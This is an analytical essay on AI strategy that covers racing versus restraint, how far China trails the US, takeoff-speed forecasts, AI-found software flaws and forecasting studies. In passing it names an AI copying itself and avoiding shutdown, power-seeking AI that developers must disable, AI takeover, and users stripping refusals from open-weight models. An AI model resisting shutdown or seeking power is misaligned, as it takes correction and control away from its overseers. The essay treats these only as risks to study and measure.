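Funders of defenses have more to gain from studying this balance. Suppose cases of a new disease, unchecked, double every five days. In the 100 days it takes to produce a vaccine, they double 20 times and grow about a million-fold. Halving that time would limit the growth to about a thousand-fold, so the outbreak would be about a thousand times smaller when the vaccine arrived. But the vaccine still has to reach people, so a funder would want to know whether the slow step is design, which AI could speed up, or manufacturing and delivery. If it is delivery, masks and air filters bought in advance may do more good than better vaccine design.

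### Weapons between states

The military balance matters mainly to the decision whether to race. No country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, but Jervis considered the ability to destroy the attacker in return equivalent to a strong defense. As long as enough of a country's weapons would survive a first strike, it can be secure at modest cost and gains nothing by shooting first.

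AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by locating the submarines and missiles that are supposed to survive a first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that swarms of autonomous weapons could disable the systems that commanders use to order a counterattack. They warn that the mere impression that a rival can do these things might undermine deterrence.

If submarines will stay hidden, a country with far better AI still can't overcome a nuclear rival without risking its own cities. The winner of the race gains less and the loser can live with the result, so both have less reason to race. Learning that AI will reveal the submarines has a less predictable effect. Winning becomes more valuable, but a rival also becomes more likely to attack before it falls too far behind. One government might race harder and another might seek an agreement, while some theorists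 would prefer a single dominant coalition.

### Stolen weights and the case against racing

A leader can lose its lead overnight if a rival steals its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point in a broader argument that racing is against a country's interests, even if the country cares only about itself. They start with the game that advocates of racing assume and change its payoffs as the argument proceeds.

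| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The second row reflects several largely independent dangers, including AI takeover, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, and a preventive war. Alignment research would remove only the first. The others require laws and diplomacy, and a race leaves little time for either. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that shows a model to be dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

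The third row reflects doubts about whether the winner could dominate everyone else. An AI that outperforms today's systems may give the winner little advantage over a rival only slightly behind, so the winner might need a very large lead. Weak security makes such a lead hard to keep. In 2025, AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that quick fixes over a few months could raise it to level four or five. A rival about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

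Their scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate how security affects the choice. Suppose racing alone scores 4 if the weights stay safe and 1 if a rival steals them, since both countries are then racing. If the weights stay safe with probability s, racing alone scores 1 + 3s on average, which beats the 3 for mutual restraint only if s is above two-thirds. A country that expected its rival to hold back would therefore want to know whether its companies' chance of keeping the weights safe was above two-thirds.

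In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back. It scores the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their case depends on their further claim that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. If racing is certain to make the rival race, it scores 1, and holding back scores higher on average as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds.

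They considered that plausible in 2025, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and companies were still publishing many of their best models. It is harder to believe now that Trump has described a contest with no second place. They also argue that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and that agreements with verification and penalties would make racing less attractive.

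Weak security is just as bad for a leader that wants to pause, because a pause uses up its lead and theft can erase that lead on the first day. A government that learns rivals can easily steal its weights should therefore favor better security or an agreement over racing or pausing on its own. If it learns that the weights are safe, it still faces the same choice between racing and pausing.

Strong security can make a halt less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. This works best while hackers and saboteurs can get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI systems repaired every flaw in a data center's defenses, the only threat left would be a missile strike. Jervis described a similar reversal in nuclear strategy,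 where a shield over a country's cities counts as an offensive weapon because it frees that country to attack. The deterrent also works only if both governments believe in it, so a secret study showing that sabotage would succeed would not deter anyone.

### Is the balance something to learn or something to change?

People can repair software, guard model weights and stockpile masks, whereas they can't change geographic barriers such as oceans. If defenders partly create the offense–defense balance, money for measuring it might do more good if spent on defenses. Slayton's work supports this objection, since she attributes much of the success of cyberattacks to poor management by defenders.

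The release example shows when the objection is right. The developer thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 40%, and finding out which is correct is worth 3.75. Now suppose a defensive program could lower q from 40% to 10% but would do nothing if q is already 5%. If the developer funds the program without first learning q, the average q falls to 7.5% and the release is worth 6.25 before subtracting the program's cost.

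If the program costs 1, the developer expects 5.25 by paying for it straight away. Learning q first would raise this by only 0.5, because it saves the cost of 1 only in the half of cases where the program isn't necessary. If the program costs 4, the developer expects 2.25 without the information and 4.25 with it, so the information is worth 2. The option to build defenses lowers the value of learning the balance in both cases, but nearly eliminates it only when the defenses are cheap. Automatic updates for common software are probably cheap enough. Air filters for every public building are not, so it would be worth finding out how much they help before buying them all.

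Defensive spending can also shift the balance toward offense. In the model of software flaws, suppose each side finds half the flaws and half of users install the fixes, which leaves 38 usable flaws. Giving everyone better search tools, so that each side found 90% of the flaws, would raise that number to 50, while getting every user to install the fixes would lower it to 25. A funder who tried to change the balance without understanding what drives it could easily choose to fund the search tools.

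Some balances may also be too expensive to change. Even if offense has a hundred-to-one advantage, a rich country can afford the $100 million it takes to stop a small group that spends $1 million, but stopping a hostile state that spends $10 billion would cost $1 trillion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about cybersecurity, where the balance matters most between powerful states because neither can simply outspend the other. A government can therefore often build defenses against small groups before it has a good estimate of the balance. It needs the estimate first when it faces another great power, because if defense costs much more than attack, the money would do more good if spent on negotiating and verifying an agreement.

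## How well can each of the three be measured today?

Nobody can measure the AI lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance directly. Analysts have test scores, statements from AI companies and counts of software flaws, but these are only indirect evidence of what a decision-maker needs to know. There is far more data on the lead than on the other two, yet estimates of it in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to a year.

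### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

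The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model that was then six months old.

Other estimates are further apart. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote, after new Chinese models came out in July, that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's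 going on." A report by the think tank CNAS, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Many analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. The two lags can differ, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American companies release weights. But most of the best open models are Chinese, so people often use one lag as a stand-in for the other. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average in the first months of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.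 The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
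| Barry | Open and closed models, cybersecurity only | November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 3 months |

### Why a 3% gap and an eight-month lag can both be right

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reports the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and China Daily reports that it fell to around 3% by October. By this measure, China seemed to have almost caught up, while other analysts were still reporting lags of half a year or more.

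An AI lead can be measured as the percentage gap between two scores on the same day, or as a lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's score. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, only 5% higher. But Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate closing the gap would take almost seven months.

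The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the 5% gap would become 13%, even though the models hadn't changed. The lag in months would stay the same, which makes it the better measure for strategy.

Easy tests shrink the percentage further. The table compares CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 with those for GPT-5.5, which came out eight weeks before it.

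| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition math (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 1% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Repairing public software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 47% |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 47% |

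Math scores can't exceed 100%, so a follower can catch up in score once the leader reaches that limit. The average gap is 4% on the first three tests and 47% on the last two.

The measured gap also depends partly on whether developers can see the test. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so its tasks are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Secrecy can't fully explain the wider gap, though, because the gap is just as wide on ExploitBench, which is public.

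The same model can look level with the frontier or far behind it, depending on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models at front-end coding in the Arena rankings, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 couldn't take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

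The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. After another 29 days, the unchanged model was 93 days behind. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure came shortly after a DeepSeek release, when the gap was likely to look small.

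Analysts can estimate different lags from the same scores, depending on their method. Top scores jump when new models are released, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K2.6, for example, scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, five counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and almost seven using a straight line between them. scaling01 prefers smooth lines, which can still err, but not always in the same direction.

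Epoch's figures for open models show a similar discrepancy. Their average gap was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year, but Epoch puts their average lag at four months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress at that rate. Some of that error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, so the lag should be less uncertain than the score.

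### Is the gap closing?

In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in one popular index and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones on December 3. Across 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was three months behind closed ones on December 3. His figures for the lag of major open releases since 2024 range from about two to six months, with no steady decline.

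Such trends mislead partly because any fixed set of tests eventually becomes easy for everyone. SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests from the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023 the open model Llama 2 scored about half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost matching GPT-4o's 95.5. But by then OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the frontier had moved to harder tasks.

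Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Dborin's similar extrapolation failed, which is a good reason not to plan around that date.

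### What the lag leaves out

A government that wants to know how long it could pause needs the catch-up time, which depends on the follower's own research as well as on the lag. Test scores can't separate what a follower discovered from what it copied. This is especially hard with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The United States has accused Chinese developers of distillation on an "industrial scale", but sources disagree about how much it explains the shrinking gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, November).

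If the official is right, the lag makes China look closer to independent leadership than it is. Its progress would then slow if American companies stopped releasing models or blocked the copying. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. Distillation can pass on only what appears in the original model's outputs, and American companies' safeguards block many requests for exploits. But K3 could also have done badly because Moonshot spent less effort on hacking, so its results can't be used to measure how much of China's progress is spillover.

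Compute is only slightly easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored five points lower on Epoch's index, but it labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative". Training one model is also only part of what a laboratory does with its chips, and a country's total compute is even harder to estimate. In China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, says that China has built a lot of computing capacity but that its chips use incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting models. A count of chips would therefore overstate how much compute Chinese researchers can use.

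Most of the estimates above put the lead at three to nine months. That range is too wide to show whether the lead is long enough for an agreement with an independent rival to hold in Gan's model.

Unreleased models are the other large omission. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier with private models. The true lead is

true lead = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

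Suppose the public lag is three months, American companies hold back new models for four months, and Chinese companies hold them back for one. The true lead would be six months, twice what the tests show. If the delays were reversed, there would be no lead.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that release delays can also change what companies do. The mutual restraint in its main model depends on each firm seeing at once if the other speeds up. An extension assumes that a new model stays secret for a fixed time L before the firm releases it. A firm that secretly races then gets a head start:

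hidden lead = (1 − g) × L

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed. If safety research runs at half that speed and models stay secret for six months, the side that cheats gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it doesn't recover those three months.

Whether the firms hold back depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research. If the danger is low, they race no matter how short the delay is. If it is high enough, they can hold back no matter how long the delay is, because neither would want to race even in secret. At levels in between, they can keep holding back only if the delay is below some limit.

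That limit is very sensitive to the danger. Raising the danger by half (from 0.6 to 0.9 in the model's units) makes the limit seven times as long, when calculated from the paper's equations with the growth and discount rates from one of its examples. This calculation assumes the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. A regulator would therefore need to know how dangerous companies' progress is to work out how quickly they must disclose it.

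Placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, as Amodei has proposed, would shorten the delay. The paper names METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as an example. The evaluators would help only if the rival learned what they found, since a confidential report to the laboratory's own board would keep the lead hidden. The model covers two firms, though its authors think it might also apply to the United States and China. Between countries, the main difficulty would be getting evaluators admitted at all.

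### Is AI already speeding up its own research?

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Mozilla. That figure is ten months old, and stronger models have come out since.

Small differences in the estimated doubling time soon produce large differences in forecast task length. If task length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates for closed models, a task length of 12 hours grows to about 54 hours after a year. If it doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, it grows to 96 hours. Measuring longer tasks is also slow and expensive, because paid experts have to spend days or weeks on each one.

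Forecasters use these task-length trends in simulations like the AI Futures Model, but task length is not the same as research speed. A model that can do a week of well-defined programming may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run. It may also succeed only half the time, so a person has to check which attempts worked.

The shape of the trend is also inconclusive, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Over much the same period, the length of tasks AI can complete grew exponentially. Analysts have to look for a change in the trend, and the only clear one in Epoch's index came with reasoning models, not with AI taking over research.

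In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organizational investment.

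Both halves of that report can be true. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on a project writing code and the rest planning experiments and waiting for them to run. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 80% as long, so research would be only 1.25 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research.

On November 29, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). The company may have learned something in the seven weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely. Both statements could also be right if the easy ideas have run out, because AI might then be doing a growing share of the work while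 progress only keeps its old pace. More frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, since a company can release four small improvements instead of one large one.

The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, but it describes one company over one period. A better test would be to give some research teams the newest AI tools and others older ones, then compare how long similar projects take. Even that would measure only today's speed-up, and a government most needs to know how the speed-up will grow as models improve.

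### Are hackers or maintainers gaining more?

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

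Even so, the counts don't show that offense is winning. Defenders know about the flaws in the public record, so a large increase could mean they are finding old problems. Investigators may also discover months later that attackers had been using a flaw, which would raise the 1.4% for 2026. The counts also leave out flaws that only attackers know about and what attack and defense cost.

Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws suggests that defenders are now held back more by repairing flaws than by finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that a critical review by VulnCheck in November counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, though some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show. Better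 searching won't help defenders much until repairs catch up, because users can't install fixes that haven't been written.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report that comes closer to measuring cost. Open-source developers often publish a fix's code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. In October Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. This gives the attacker's cost, at least for one browser. Calculating the ratio of attack to defense costs would also require the cost of shipping updates faster, which might be quite low.

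PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, provided a real test. On October 21 its developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*. News had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, reported no mass exploitation.

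Defenders did better than attackers in that first week. But millions of people were paying attention, and most of the 100,000 flaws won't get that much attention. A quiet intrusion might also take months to discover. The episode is good evidence that a coordinated emergency response can work, but we can't infer much from it about flaws in obscure software that nobody rushes to repair.

Laboratory tests of hacking measure only the attacker's side. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had left a path to the goal open. The same model might fail against a well-run bank or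 do better against a neglected hospital. A test of the offense–defense balance would put AI on both sides and vary how much each side could spend.

### Biological risk

Biological attacks are too rare to provide useful statistics, so analysts test what information AI models can and will provide. The CNAS report in Huxiu cites a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, compared with a human average of 22.6%. R1 came out in January 2025, and today's models are much stronger in general. The test also measures only knowledge, and someone trying to make a pathogen would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work without anyone noticing.

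In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model could do badly by giving long, wrong answers. And users can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway.

Neither test can show whether a release has a 0.01% or a 1% chance of leading to an attack, though that difference could decide whether the release is worthwhile. A trial in which novices attempt harmless versions of the laboratory steps, with and without AI, would come closer, but it would leave out the defensive side of the balance: vaccines, masks and air filters.

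### How good is each measure?

The lead in publicly available models is the best measured of the three. The figures for takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance are further from what decision-makers need, and the biological evidence is the weakest.

| Unknown | What analysts measure | Error | Delay | How well it stands in for what the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Months since the leader had the follower's score | Most estimates are between 3 and 9 months | Weeks for public models, unknown for private ones | Fair for the public lag, poor for catch-up time |
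| Lead | Percentage gap in scores | 1% to 47% for the same two models | Days or weeks | Poor, because it depends on the scale and the difficulty of the tests |
| Takeoff speed | Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubling times of 4 to 5.5 months | Months, and longer as tasks grow | Fair for current progress, poor for the pace late in takeoff |
| Takeoff speed | Companies' reports on their own research | Unknown, and DeepMind's two statements point different ways | Up to the company | The right subject, but only for today's speed-up |
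| Balance in software | Flaws recorded, exploited and fixed | Misses secret flaws and undetected attacks | Months for some attacks to surface | Poor, because it leaves out cost and damage |
| Balance in software | Cost of turning a repair into an exploit | One browser, six releases | Weeks or months | Good for one kind of attack, with no figure for defense |
| Balance in biology | Knowledge tests and refusal rates | Large, because neither measures success in a laboratory | Almost two years for the virology result | Very poor |

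## What can forecasts and war games add?

Benchmarks and counts of software flaws describe the present. A government choosing between racing and halting also needs to know how the next few years will go and how its rivals will respond. Forecasters try to predict the next few years, and war games, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, can help it anticipate rivals' responses.

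### Which answers would change people's minds?

The answer to a popular forecasting question, such as when AI will match human intelligence, may do little to change anyone's view of the danger. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change it more.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named fairly likely events that would change that estimate a lot, and further events that would matter if the first ones happened. These branching chains are the conditional trees. The researchers turned them into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. One is whether AI systems will,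 by 2030, restrict people's lives on a large scale, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well if learning the answer would, on average, change their extinction estimates a lot.

In a simplified version, suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would change their estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would change it by an average of 18 points, so the question about the event scores 44% of the maximum. An event that would greatly change everyone's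 estimate but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

The real scores were much lower. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the researchers' questions were nine times as informative on average.

| Question | Share of the largest possible score |
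|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems restrict people's lives on a large scale | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.6% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.4% |
| Success of "superalignment" (best of the popular questions) | 0.3% |

None of the five best questions is about who is ahead, but the one about pathogens is relevant to the offense–defense balance, and the one about revenue to the pace of progress.

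### An answer can change the best choice without changing the risk

Lead size features little in that list, partly because the measure tracks beliefs about extinction. An answer that would change a government's best strategy can score zero if it leaves those beliefs unchanged.

Suppose China is equally likely to take a long or a short time to catch up, and the risk of catastrophe depends on what the United States does. The numbers are invented.

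| | Risk if the US pauses | Risk if the US races |
|---|---|---|
| Long catch-up time | 5% | 15% |
| Short catch-up time | 15% | 5% |

A forecaster who thinks Washington is equally likely to pause or race, whatever the catch-up time, puts the risk at 10%. Learning the catch-up time would not change that estimate, so the question of catch-up time scores zero. But a government that learned the catch-up time could choose the right strategy and halve the risk.

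Forecasters could fix this by estimating the risk under each strategy separately. The score would then be much closer to the value of information for a decision. But each person would have to make 600 estimates to cover 75 questions with two possible answers each under four strategies. McCaslin and colleagues already consider their method labor-intensive, and many of the estimates from their eight raters were quick judgments about very unlikely events.

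### Twenty-two people who couldn't persuade each other

In a second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and looking for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

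The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A discovery would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, while years of progress without one would reassure the other side. Yet the participants' own estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A change that small would rarely shift a government's estimate of the risk enough to change its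 choice. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities would do little to narrow the disagreement, although people often discuss them.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerned what happens after AI reaches human level. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. This difference comes partly from views about takeoff speed, how slowly society changes and how hard it would be for AI to overcome human resistance. None of the 2030 questions captured takeoff speed well, probably because takeoff might not have started by then.

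### A model of takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a more direct attempt to forecast takeoff. It simulates the leading developer's progress in three stages. First, AI becomes able to replace all of the developer's programmers. Next, it matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without human help until its lead over the best humans at virtually every mental task is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

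Whether the last stage is fast depends largely on whether improvements in AI's taste speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding good ideas slows it down. If they do, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and nothing else changes.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
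|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 times | 45 months | 13 years |

In the December 2025 version, the median value was 1.2. Doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as fast as in the first row. The model also includes growth in compute, so its slow cases are faster than this table suggests. But a modest change in this value still separates a takeoff of a year or two from one that lasts more than a decade, and nobody can yet measure it for future systems.

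Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own estimates. It gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. He then raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. His adjustment moved the median from more than three years to less than three, which could matter a lot to a government planning a treaty, but it still left a 40% chance that the transition would take longer. Takeoff itself would be shorter than these periods, which start when AI automates coding, somewhat before it automates research as a whole.

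Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff would start. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and thought arguments over how to model it mattered more than better data.

The 2026 updates have mostly borne him out. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The mid-2026 update changed the dates only slightly but added a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled their speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow 19-fold, which takes just over four doublings, or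 about 21 months.

All of this evidence concerns the start of takeoff. The forecast length of takeoff changed because the forecasters changed their equations. They added the time it takes to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new discovery, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A third forecaster also capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each. That rule alone halves the chance of a takeoff lasting more than five years. This is a reasonable allowance for faster chip production, but governments shouldn't mistake the narrower forecast for new evidence.

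The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, without new limits from governments. The newest version can also simulate policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A government choosing between strategies can therefore compare takeoff with and without a limit, which is more useful than a single date.

### How good have AI forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

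| Prediction | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard math test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
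| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd made one of his mistakes because he didn't know whether that would last. He often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was too slow because the new trend continued. Forecasters may face the same problem early in takeoff, when they will have to decide whether research that has been faster for a few months will stay that way.

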